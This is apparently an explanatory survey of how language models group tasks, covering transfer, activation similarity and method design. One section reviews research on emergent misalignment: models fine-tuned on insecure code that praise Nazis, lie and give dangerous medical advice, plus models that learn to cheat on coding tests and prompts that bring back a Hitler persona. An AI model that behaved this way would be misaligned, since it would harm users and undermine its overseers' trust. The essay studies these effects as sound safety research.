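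Transfer between filler-gap paradigms also averages close to 0, but here it is because positive and negative effects cancel out. The standard deviation is 1.0, compared with 0.26 for binding, because the paradigms form two clusters, and learning one paradigm helps with others in its cluster and interferes with those in the other. Some of these paradigms contrast "that" with a question word. In one, "I know who you met" is correct and "I know that you met" is incomplete. In another, "I know that you met him" is correct and "I know who you met him" is wrong. A model that simply learned to prefer "who" would improve on the first and get worse on the second.

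Irregular forms, which linguists treat as one topic, are the extreme case. They have only two paradigms, one for adjectives ("the broken vase", not "the broke vase") and one for verbs ("she broke it", not "she broken it"). A transfer of −0.97 means that training on one removed nearly all of the accuracy on the other, leaving it far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model had probably learned to prefer one of the two word forms everywhere, so the rules it learned from the two paradigms contradicted each other.

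The linguists' grouping fitted the larger models better overall, although the result for binding did not change and the conflict between irregular forms grew. This trend may not hold for current models, because all three models learned only from Wikipedia text, none did very well on BLiMP, and the largest has about a fifth as many parameters as the smaller OLMo 2 models. Weber and colleagues also warn that their training and test sentences come from the same templates, so a model may have learned quirks of the templates instead of grammar. The eight paradigms for determiner-noun agreement are close variants of one another, which may have raised their score.

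### Insecure code for two kinds of request

In a contrastive task pair, the query stays the same while the instruction and the answer change. A series of AI safety studies instead kept the answer the same and changed the request.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with code containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This effect, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour much more widely, is called *emergent misalignment*.

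Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. A person might describe both insecure datasets as training in writing insecure code, but they transferred very differently to other conversations. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request matters because a legitimate purpose explains the insecure answer without implying bad intent.

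Later results make this contrast less clear. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and again found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they presented the same questions as material for a class, with a note about legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. With GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, the educational wording produced only 0.3% misaligned answers. So in GPT-4.1, the educational requests in the training data seem to have limited where the misalignment appeared without preventing it entirely.

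### Inoculation prompting

The educational result inspired a more general technique. In *inoculation prompting*, a researcher adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it when testing the model. For example, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same capitalised Spanish answers with two different system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation). With "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. With an instruction about capitals, it learned to answer in Spanish but not to use capitals.

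The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" removed almost all the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code and on two other datasets. The models still wrote insecure code, so the prompt separated two effects of the same training. A prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded placebo saying only that users often ask for code didn't.

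Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trained answers less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The arithmetic of training makes this plausible. For each token in an example answer, training pushes up the token's logit in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If an instruction raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the instruction explains:

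$$A = \log \frac{P(y \mid x, s)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Here $P(y \mid x, s)$ is the model's probability, before training, of giving the answer $y$ when the prompt includes the instruction $s$, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability without it. The more likely the instruction makes the unwanted answers, the less the update has to raise their probability.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether instructions that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training would inoculate better, as this idea predicts. They did in four cases, with correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. In a fifth case, the model was a base model and none of the instructions elicited the behaviour, so the prediction couldn't be tested properly. Unrelated instructions worked much less well. But small changes in wording could matter a lot, even between instructions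 that most people would call paraphrases. When they trained a model on answers that agree with a user's solution to a maths problem, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with wrong solutions far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

An experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that the instruction's effect depends on what it means to the model. They first taught a small model to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob" and in capitals after "You are Alice". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob" now worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, although it doesn't mention Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well, and they couldn't explain why.

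Later results on inoculation prompting are mostly favourable. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the benefit in reinforcement learning with a 70-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat on coding tests. They note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in a similar replication. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim, which requires more than suppressing agreement.

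Jose and Stastny also tried to deliver the same message before the training, by fine-tuning the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as acceptable. The model then described such cheating favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. The model's description of cheating was therefore a poor predictor of how learning to cheat would affect it.

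### Rival explanations

Inoculation might work simply because the instruction is present in training and absent in testing. A model could learn to misbehave only when it sees a particular sentence, whatever the sentence means. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) calls this *conditionalization* and tests for it in seven setups.

In models trained on insecure code, one irrelevant system prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, and training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another did too. The reduction disappeared when Riché and Warncke replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with many rewordings. Only one of their two inoculation prompts worked, and it asked directly for insecure code, while the other described general misalignment. This is another problem, because if a prompt already makes the model give the trained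 answers, the model has almost nothing left to learn and may not change.

They used weaker models than Tan and colleagues, with one training run per result, but still conclude that when inoculation works well, it mainly involves a genuine effect on the targeted behaviour. The failed placebo and the "You are Bob" result support this. So does *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, which found that part of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If the prompt were only a trigger, including it should have fully restored the behaviour.

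Conditionalization can't easily explain the original educational result either, because the requests in that dataset varied in wording. But they shared a theme, and the 7.1% that Dubiński and colleagues found suggests that GPT-4.1 had partly associated the misbehaviour with that theme.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the original effect to narrow training eroding the model's earlier safety training. This alone wouldn't explain why training on the same insecure answers does much less damage when they follow a different request. In the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of Wichers and colleagues' project offers another explanation. On this account, the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training on them doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona". This is close to the explanation based on surprise, and the results so far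 don't clearly distinguish the two.

### Which prompts bring the behaviour back

Some prompts make an inoculated model misbehave again, including some that a person wouldn't expect to. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could have this effect. Dubiński and colleagues used the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to inoculate a model against adopting Hitler's persona. The persona often returned after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite.

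Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether the model's own activations could predict this. They inoculated Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters against emergent misalignment from five datasets. The 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt, which does ask for malice outright. For many other system prompts, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation just before the answer and the average activation over the inoculated training examples. They compared this with the similarity of the prompt's text to the inoculation prompt, according to a text-embedding model. The table gives the rank correlations of each measure with how often the behaviour returned:

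| Behaviour and model | Activations | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Here, distance between activations predicts where a learned behaviour will reappear, even though such distance needn't have any connection with behaviour. It is a better predictor than similarity of meaning judged from outside the model. The evidence comes from one family of models and is correlational, so it doesn't show that moving an activation closer to the training examples would make the behaviour reappear.

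### Direction, recipe and a changed model

Transfer can be larger in one direction than in the other. Practising long sums would probably help with short sums more than practising short sums would help with long ones. Gradient alignment can't show this asymmetry, because the cosine of two gradients is the same in either order. Normalisation can also create an asymmetry. Suppose training on each of two tasks raises accuracy on the other by 3 percentage points. If one task starts at 95% and the other at 50%, dividing each gain by the gap to 100% gives transfers of 0.6 and 0.06.

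Measured transfer also depends on how the model is trained and tested. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25.0% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. The transfer could therefore look negligible or large, depending on the format tested. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt. When they tested it with that prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if the training answers had come from GPT-4.1 itself, and 21.6% if they had come from another model.

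Transfer describes a model after training has changed it. Fine-tuning on antonyms might create or remove a separation between antonyms and comparatives. Gradients come from the unchanged model, but they show how it would learn the two tasks, which may differ from how it currently performs them.

For the adjective pair, a researcher could fine-tune a model on antonyms for half the adjectives and test comparatives on the other half, then swap the tasks. Interference would be easy to recognise because the two tasks never have the same answer for an adjective. If the model starts answering "short" when asked for the comparative of "tall", training on antonyms has affected how it responds to the comparative instruction. If comparatives improve, the model may only have learned to answer with a single word, so the researcher would also need to train a copy on an unrelated task with one-word answers,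 such as naming an animal's colour. Accuracy on comparatives may already be close to 100%, in which case the probabilities of "taller" and "short" would be a more sensitive measure than the model's answers.

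## Why human and model groupings of tasks diverge

Linguists classify both "the broken vase" and "she broke it" as irregular forms, but training a model on one reduced its accuracy on the other to nearly zero. Such a mismatch can have several causes, and more than one may apply at once.

### How a mismatch can arise

People usually sort tasks by a rule or a purpose. A base model learns by lowering a loss that depends only on the probability it gives to each token $x_t$ of a text:

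$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The formula has no term for the task, so a task's name matters only when it appears in the text. The formula therefore allows a model to treat tasks that share a name differently when they require conflicting predictions, as the irregular forms did, and to use one shortcut for two tasks with different names when it lowers the loss on both.

The format of an answer hardly affects a person's idea of the task, but it changes the next token a model has to produce, which might be the word "sweet" for an open-ended prompt and an option letter for a multiple-choice one. This may be why function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts.

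Wording matters because a model's activations retain some information about the words it has just read. Two instructions that a person would call paraphrases can therefore have different effects, as when Wichers and colleagues replaced "Respond" with "Behave" in an inoculation prompt. Changing how a task is presented alters more than the wording. Someone who knows what an antonym is can work from an instruction or from examples, but a model has to infer the task from a description in one case and by comparing word pairs in the other. Davidson and colleagues found only a modest overlap between the attention heads that models use for instructions and those they use for examples.

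A model may also be bad at one of the tasks being compared. It might then have some of the right components but not use them properly, as with the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium on the colour task. Comparing that task with one the model does well would understate how similar the two could be.

People also name tasks at a convenient level of detail, whereas a model can pick up broader or narrower regularities. For example, a Gemma model represented giving one antonym and giving three antonyms as separate clusters. The grouping can change from layer to layer, since later layers build on what earlier ones computed. Qwen3.5-27B grouped grid puzzles by layout in its early layers and by action in later ones.

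Researchers can deal with some of these causes by matching the answer formats, rewording the instructions, presenting the task in both forms and reporting every layer. If a mismatch still remains, and the model is good at both tasks, it is more likely that the model divides the tasks differently from people.

### Clusters that form during training

Most of the evidence on activations so far comes from finished models, where we can't observe how a grouping develops. Wu and Varshney (2024), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, followed this process by training a six-layer model from scratch on an artificial language. Each task was a short list of random pairings of one symbol with another. Each task had several families of instructions, each with its own pattern of symbols, so two instructions for the same task could look nothing alike. Many tasks shared their queries,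 so the model couldn't identify the task from the query alone.

They also created some hard cases by changing one word of an instruction to make a new task with the same queries but different answers. The original and new tasks form contrastive pairs, though they are not called that.

Wu and Varshney recorded the activations at the query during training and grouped them with a standard clustering algorithm, without using task labels. The clusters matched the tasks more closely as training went on, and the match tended to be closer in higher layers. When the training data included the hard cases, the match eventually scored above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. The model had therefore learned to separate instructions that differed by one word and to group instructions that looked unrelated. Within the task clusters were smaller clusters for families of instructions and for individual pairs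 of symbols.

This result is encouraging if we hope that models group tasks as people do, but the experiment's design made it likely. The pairs were random, so the model couldn't predict the answer without identifying the task. The training objective therefore required the same distinctions as the researchers' labels, which may not be true of ordinary text.

In another experiment, Wu and Varshney first trained a model to predict a task's label from its instruction. The model then learned the tasks faster, and reached a higher accuracy, than a model first trained only on the text of the instructions. A human label can evidently help a model learn when the model has to predict it.

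They also tested language models trained on ordinary text, using tasks from three categories: knowledge, linguistic and translation. ChatGPT wrote 50 wordings of each task description. The table compares the clusters with three labellings, using the adjusted Rand index (1 is a perfect match):

| Model | Category | Task description | Description and query |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.872 | 0.438 | 0.903 |
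| LLaMA-2-7B-Instruct | 0.756 | 0.339 | 0.890 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.697 | 0.485 | 0.345 |

Wu and Varshney treat each category as one task, which makes "antonym" and "plural" the same task. The middle column is closer to what most people mean by "task", but the clusters in the two LLaMA models match it less well than they match very broad categories or very narrow ones (rewordings of one description with the same query).

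I wouldn't read too much into this clustering, because the scores come from the layer that best fitted the categories. Some of the clustering may also reflect the query words, since the activations come from the query, and a knowledge task about countries has different queries from a linguistic task about verbs.

### How the training task shapes the geometry

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used the same 5,075 real cities throughout and changed only the task. The models received the cities as code numbers, without any coordinates. The seven tasks required geometric facts about the cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle that three of them form.

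Models trained on a single task arranged the same cities very differently depending on the task. Training on distance produced thread-like structures, angles produced a two-dimensional surface, and compass directions produced scattered fragments. Measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), the distance models were especially unlike the others, which Park says wasn't obvious from intuition about the task. The results also varied considerably between models trained on the same task from different random starting points.

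A model trained only to decide whether two line segments cross failed to learn the task, and its CKA with models trained on the other tasks was close to zero. Someone who saw only the similarity scores might mistake this failure for evidence that the task is very unusual.

In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether relations that mathematicians recognise affect small transformers. Their tasks concern permutations, or orderings of a list of numbers. A *descent* is a place where a number is followed by a smaller one, so 3, 1, 4, 2 has two descents. The *recoils* of a permutation are the descents of its inverse, the list that gives the position of each number. The inverse here is 2, 4, 1, 3, which has one descent, so the original has one recoil.

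Meng and colleagues trained each model on one property and compared the models using CKA, a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. The average was 0.138 for eight pairs of properties with a known mathematical relation and 0.090 for the other pairs. If the relations made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. The relations seem to matter, but even models trained on related properties were not very similar.

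If the descent model processes a permutation and the recoil model processes its inverse, both models have to count the same thing. Matching the inputs in this way raised the CKA for all eight relations, compared with using the same input or the wrong transformation. Two models can therefore do related work that is harder to detect when they receive identical inputs.

Contrastive task pairs inherently have this limitation. "State the past tense" and "state the present tense" might have more in common when the first is given "go" and the second is given "went". This is only an analogy, though, because Meng and colleagues, like Park, compared separate models rather than two tasks in one model.

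### The same function with different representations

Distances between activations can also diverge from human groupings because they are only loosely tied to what a network does. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show this for a network with two layers of weights and no non-linear steps. If $\mathbf{W}_1$ turns the input into activations and $\mathbf{W}_2$ turns the activations into the output, then for any invertible matrix $\mathbf{Q}$,

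$$\mathbf{W}_2 \mathbf{W}_1 \mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}_2 \mathbf{Q}^{-1})(\mathbf{Q} \mathbf{W}_1)\, \mathbf{x}$$

The network on the right gives the same output as the one on the left for every input, but its activations are different. Suppose two inputs produce the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the network on the left, which are at right angles. If $\mathbf{Q}$ multiplies the first number by 10, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The second layer then divides the first number by 10, so the output doesn't change.

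Braun and colleagues show that a network's activations can take almost any form without changing its outputs, and illustrate this with a linear network whose activations draw an elephant. They then altered a small non-linear network trained to classify handwritten digits so that its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while its classifications of the training images stayed the same. Conversely, two networks with identical activations can produce different outputs because their second layers differ.

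Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, reach what looks like a conflicting conclusion. They argue that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, though not necessary. In their definition, two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are functionally similar for a task with answer $Y$ if neither adds any information about the answer to what the other already provides:

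$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = I(Z_1; Y \mid Z_2) = 0$$

Two representations are representationally similar if they have the same information about the whole input $X$, not only about the answer $Y$. When the answer depends only on the input, representations with the same information about the input must also have the same information about the answer. The reverse doesn't follow, since two representations can both preserve the answer but discard different details of the input.

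The conflict with Braun and colleagues arises because the two papers use "functional" differently. Almudévar and Ortega mean what a suitable decoder *could* extract from the activations, whereas Braun and colleagues mean what the network's own second layer does with them. Researchers who claim that two tasks are functionally similar inside a model need to specify which meaning they intend. Probes measure what a decoder can extract, while activation patching is closer to measuring what the network does with the activations.

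Almudévar and Ortega also show that similarity depends on which transformations the observer may apply. Suppose the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are stretched to (10, 1) and (10, −1). An observer who may only rotate activations and rescale them uniformly would find that the representation had changed, while one who may use any linear map could undo the stretch and would find no difference. In tests on 58 image classifiers, similarity was always higher for the more flexible observer. CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA) closely tracked the scores of the observer limited to rotation and scaling, so a low value on either doesn't rule out a linear relation between two representations.

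The classifiers' representations also generally scored as more similar when they had to support 20 broad classes of image instead of 100 narrow ones. Neither paper tested language models, so it is an open question how much these effects distort comparisons between real instructions.

### Whether a model has a grouping of its own

So many choices affect the result that one might doubt whether a model has a grouping of tasks at all. The sceptical argument goes roughly like this:

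1. Two tasks are never simply similar. They are similar in some respect.
2. Each measure of similarity picks out a different respect.
3. The measures lead to different groupings.
4. Nothing about the model makes one of these respects the right one.
5. So the model has no grouping of its own, only the groupings that researchers produce by choosing a measure.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman defended the first premise in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970). He argues that any two things have some property in common, so sharing a property can't be what makes things similar. Counting shared properties doesn't help either, because if every possible group of things counts as a property, any two of $n$ things share $2^{n-2}$ properties. The eight tasks that Bigoulaeva and colleagues used can form 255 groups, and each pair of tasks appears together in 64 of them. By this count, antonyms are as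 similar to sarcasm detection as they are to comparatives.

Goodman argues that even if we count only the important properties, which ones are important depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about its destination. Once somebody names the property being compared, the word "similar" becomes unnecessary, because saying that two suitcases are similar in weighing 20 kilos just means that they both weigh 20 kilos.

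The first premise and most of the second seem right. The third is true but easy to exaggerate, because some measures agree fairly well. For example, gradient alignment and transfer agreed fairly well in Weber and colleagues' grammar models.

The fourth premise is the weak point. A pilot's interest in weight isn't arbitrary, because weight affects whether the plane can take off, and a suitcase's weight doesn't depend on what the pilot thinks. Similarly, a researcher can justify a measure of task similarity by what it predicts. For example, Kwon and colleagues wanted to know which prompts would bring back a trained habit. Similarity between activations predicted this better than similarity between texts, so someone with that question has a good reason to prefer the activations.

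Human groupings can also predict transfer between tasks. Most people would group finding the number before a given one with finding the number after it. Meng and colleagues gave small transformers twenty examples of the first task. Models that had already trained on eight tasks, including the second, reached 72% accuracy, while models trained without the second reached 17%. The results varied a lot between runs, and removing a task also changed how much the models practised the others.

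The layers after a given activation also provide a standard of similarity that the researcher doesn't have to invent, because only some differences in the activation affect them. Swapping activations between prompts tests which differences do, although the researcher still has to choose the layer and position.

On this reply, a model has a different grouping of tasks for each thing that somebody might want to predict, rather than the single grouping that the phrase "the model's own similarity" suggests. But the sceptic's conclusion is also too strong, because once a researcher has chosen what to predict, the model determines which tasks belong together.

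Another of Goodman's points survives the reply. He imagines three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour is on all three. Tasks can be like this too:

- say whether an adjective is a comparative (yes or no)
- translate an adjective into French
- say whether an animal can fly, answering in French (*oui* or *non*)

In a group of three tasks, the first two might have adjectives as queries, the last two might have answers in French, and the first and last might be yes-or-no questions. An algorithm could reasonably put all three in one cluster, but a researcher looking for a defining feature shared by all three wouldn't find one.

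### Where groupings may converge

Human and model groupings don't have to differ. Park also trained models on two or three of the city tasks at once. These models' representations were much more alike than those of the single-task models, even between models with no task in common, and their average CKA levelled off at around 0.85 in the later layers. The single-task models were also accurate at their own tasks, so competence alone doesn't explain the difference.

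Park takes this as partial support for Huh and colleagues' *multitask scaling hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, fewer representations work well for many tasks at once than for a few, so models that learn more tasks have less room to differ. The activations of a model trained on all seven tasks formed a recognisable map of the world along the directions in which they varied most. People draw the same map, presumably because it matches where the cities are.

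Braun and colleagues suggest another reason for convergence. Small random changes to a network's weights do the least damage when its activations reflect the structure of the task. If training favours networks that can withstand such changes, it would rule out most networks whose activations don't reflect that structure. Favouring networks that do well on new examples or withstand noise in the input wouldn't be enough to rule them out. Among the grammar models that Weber and colleagues trained, larger models also came somewhat closer to the linguists' categories.

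But models can converge on similar task groupings that differ from people's, and the evidence for convergence is limited even in these small worlds. When Meng and colleagues trained each model on four properties, CKA didn't rise consistently with the number of mathematical relations between two models' tasks. It averaged 0.29 with no related pairs, 0.28 with one, 0.27 with two and 0.36 with four.

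Park also found that learning from one task didn't always carry over to the others, even though the tasks shared a map. Park fine-tuned the trained seven-task model on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using one task at a time. When the model learned about the new cities through angles, it could use them to some extent in all the other tasks, but when it learned about them through distances, it could use them only for distances. The CKA between models trained on one task each partly predicted how well learning carried over, so the divisions between tasks had survived joint training in some form.

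The distinction between antonyms and comparatives is probably a good candidate for one that people and models share. Most comparatives end in "-er" or follow "more", and they often come before "than", so a model that can tell them from antonyms will make better predictions about ordinary text. Distinctions based on purpose are worse candidates. Somebody may want a translation to read it or to test the translator, and if the request and the translation are the same in both cases, a model has nothing to learn the difference from.

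## Choosing contrastive pairs by the model's own similarity

Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest choosing contrasts by distances between the activations for individual samples, but they don't specify which samples to use. At the final instruction token, the activation is the same whatever query follows, so the samples for each instruction have to be paraphrases of it.

### A selection procedure

A researcher could put the suggestion into practice like this:

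1. Write many instructions that fit the same queries. For adjectives, these could ask for the antonym, comparative, superlative, synonym, adverb, French translation or number of letters. Twenty instructions make 190 pairs.
2. Drop any instruction that the model can't follow, and match the answer formats as far as possible.
3. Write a paraphrase set for each instruction and divide it into two halves, keeping near-copies in the same half.
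4. Record the activation at the end of every paraphrase, at a layer chosen in advance.
5. In the first half, measure the distance between every two instructions and compare it with the spread among paraphrases of one instruction.
6. Pick pairs from the whole range of distances, and measure them again in the second half.

With 200 paraphrases per instruction, this takes 4,000 short runs of the model, which is little work compared with path tracing. The last step covers the whole range of distances because a study that used only distant pairs couldn't show whether distance matters. Even if distant pairs used different circuits, close pairs might too.

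The comparison in step 5 calls for a *permutation test*. The researcher pools the paraphrases of two instructions, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the distance between the groups. Repeating this thousands of times shows what distances arise when the labels mean nothing. If $b$ of $N$ shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

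$$p = \frac{b + 1}{N + 1}$$

With 190 pairs, some will pass by luck. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 190, which gives 1/3,800. A p-value can only be that low with at least 3,799 shuffles per pair.

### An example with invented distances

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two paraphrases of the same instruction are 0.20 apart on average. A paraphrase of the antonym instruction is 0.25 from a paraphrase of the comparative instruction, and a paraphrase of the colour instruction is 0.60 from a paraphrase of the "can it fly" instruction.

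Shuffling the labels mixes distances within and between the instructions, so the shuffled groups would be about 0.225 apart for the adjectives and 0.40 apart for the animals. With so many paraphrases, the shuffled values would probably vary little, and both real distances would pass the test easily. This is expected because a probe can already tell the tasks apart. The test can detect a difference, but it can't sort pairs into near and far.

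For that, the researcher needs to know how far rewording can move the activation when the task stays the same. Suppose half the antonym paraphrases contain "antonym" and half contain "opposite", and that two paraphrases are 0.14 apart if they share a key word and 0.26 apart if they don't, consistent with the overall average of 0.20. Changing the task from antonym to comparative then moves the activation no further than replacing one word with a synonym. It would be reasonable by this measure to call the adjective tasks near and the animal tasks far.

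Part of the 0.60 may still come from the difference in answer format. If the distance fell to 0.30 with the yes-or-no version of the colour instruction, the change of format would have removed three quarters of the excess over 0.20.

### Where people and the model could disagree

Crossing the human label with the distance gives four kinds of pair. The columns here are guesses, which the measurements could overturn:

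| | Near for the model | Far for the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Same task for people** | "State its antonym." / "State its opposite." | "State whether or not it can fly." / the same, followed by "Print 'yes' or 'no'." |
| **Different tasks for people** | Antonym / comparative | Colour / can it fly |

If the model's grouping governs its computation, the results should differ between columns and only a little between rows. For both near pairs, swapping the states at the end of the instruction should disturb the answers no more than swapping in those of a paraphrase, and the tasks should share as many attention heads as two paraphrases do. For both far pairs, the swap should disturb the answers more, and the tasks should share fewer heads. If the human label is the better guide, the results should differ between rows instead. Only the top right and bottom left cells can separate these possibilities,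 because both predict the same results in the other two.

The antonym and comparative instructions are a difficult test case because a competent model answers them differently, so its computation must differ somewhere. If the antonym state makes the model answer "short" in the filler version of the swap test, then a small difference between activations was enough to set the task, and distance poorly predicts what the model does. If the state makes "short" and "taller" equally likely, the choice between the two tasks probably depends on information elsewhere in the prompt.

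For the flying pair, a swap could only reveal damage or a change of form, such as a full sentence instead of one word, because "yes" is a good answer for a crow under both instructions. Head overlap is more useful here. Head activity differs markedly between the flying instruction's two full stops, as one would expect if this pair belongs in the right-hand column, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues didn't measure the distance between the activations.

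### Circular analysis

If a researcher picks a pair because it looks far apart, it will also look far apart when they analyse the same data. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this kind of mistake *double dipping*, which means using the same data for selection and analysis. Double dipping distorts the measurements and invalidates the statistical tests unless the result is independent of the selection.

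Suppose that all 190 pairs are really 0.25 apart, and that each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of the 190 measured distances will be about 0.30 on average. If a researcher reported that pair as the most distant, its rank would be due to chance, and its distance on new paraphrases would average 0.25.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example of the same mistake with neurons. Researchers find no overall change in firing after a manipulation, so they divide the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons now seem to have become more active and the busy ones less active. Chance alone can produce this pattern, because a neuron that happened to be unusually quiet at the first measurement will tend to be closer to its average at the second.

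Selection can also distort a comparison that the researcher didn't select for. In a simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, the researcher selects a brain region because it responds more in condition A than in condition D. In that region, A then also differs significantly from B, although the true difference is zero. The false result disappears when the researcher uses independent data to select the region. Similarly, choosing the antonym task for its distance from the colour task could inflate its measured distance from comparatives, because both measurements use the same antonym activations.

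Measuring the chosen pairs again in the second half of the paraphrases removes this inflation. But splitting the data doesn't help if an algorithm forms the groups. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) showed this with simulated data in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They drew 100 points from a single population, used an algorithm to divide them into three clusters, and tested whether two of the clusters had different averages. Over 2,000 such datasets, a standard test gave far too many false positives. They then formed the clusters on one part of the data and assigned each point in the other part to a cluster according to its nearest neighbours. The test still gave too many false positives, because grouping points by their location guarantees that the groups will be in different places.

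The procedure above avoids this problem because a held-out paraphrase written for the antonym task keeps that label wherever its activation lies. Letting an algorithm regroup the individual paraphrases would bring the problem back. Gao and colleagues offer a corrected test, which compares the observed difference only with differences from datasets that would have produced the same clusters. Their basic model assumes that all features vary independently and by the same amount, which is clearly untrue of activations with a few rogue dimensions. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) drops this assumption, but finds that estimating the covariance from the data involves a trade-off between avoiding false positives and detecting real differences.

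Held-out paraphrases protect only against pairs that look distant by chance. If the animal tasks are far apart because of their answer formats, they will be far apart in both halves of the paraphrases. Testing at another layer is also a weak check, since each layer adds to the same residual stream and may carry over whatever made the pair look distant. A different kind of measure is a much better check. If the researcher selects pairs by distance in one half and runs the swap test with the other, the selection does not guarantee the result.

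### Starting without human task names

So far the model only chooses among instructions that a person wrote, so a task nobody thought of can't enter the comparison. Weber and colleagues see this as a major weakness of their grammar study, which uses human-defined tasks as "anchors" for the space of similarities. They expect that anchors defined through the model would describe the space more accurately, but they don't say how to find them.

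One candidate method is to drop the tasks and group single predictions. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated the gradient of the loss for each one. If the model uses the same part of its machinery for two predictions, their gradients should be large in the same parameters and point in similar directions. With each gradient $\hat{\mathbf{g}}$ scaled to length 1, they measured the similarity of predictions $i$ and $j$ as

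$$1 - \frac{\arccos(\hat{\mathbf{g}}_i \cdot \hat{\mathbf{g}}_j)}{\pi}$$

which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0.5 for gradients at right angles. A clustering algorithm then divided the predictions into 400 groups.

Many of the groups made sense, though not all. Most contained predictions of the same token, usually for a common reason. One more abstract group contained predictions that continued a numbered sequence, whatever the next number was. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes each prediction relies on a single skill, which they consider unlikely, and that there was no obvious way to choose the number of groups. The method also needed so much computation that they applied it only to a model with 19 million parameters.

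Another option is to use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that learning the dictionary requires only unlabelled activations, so no one has to name a task beforehand.

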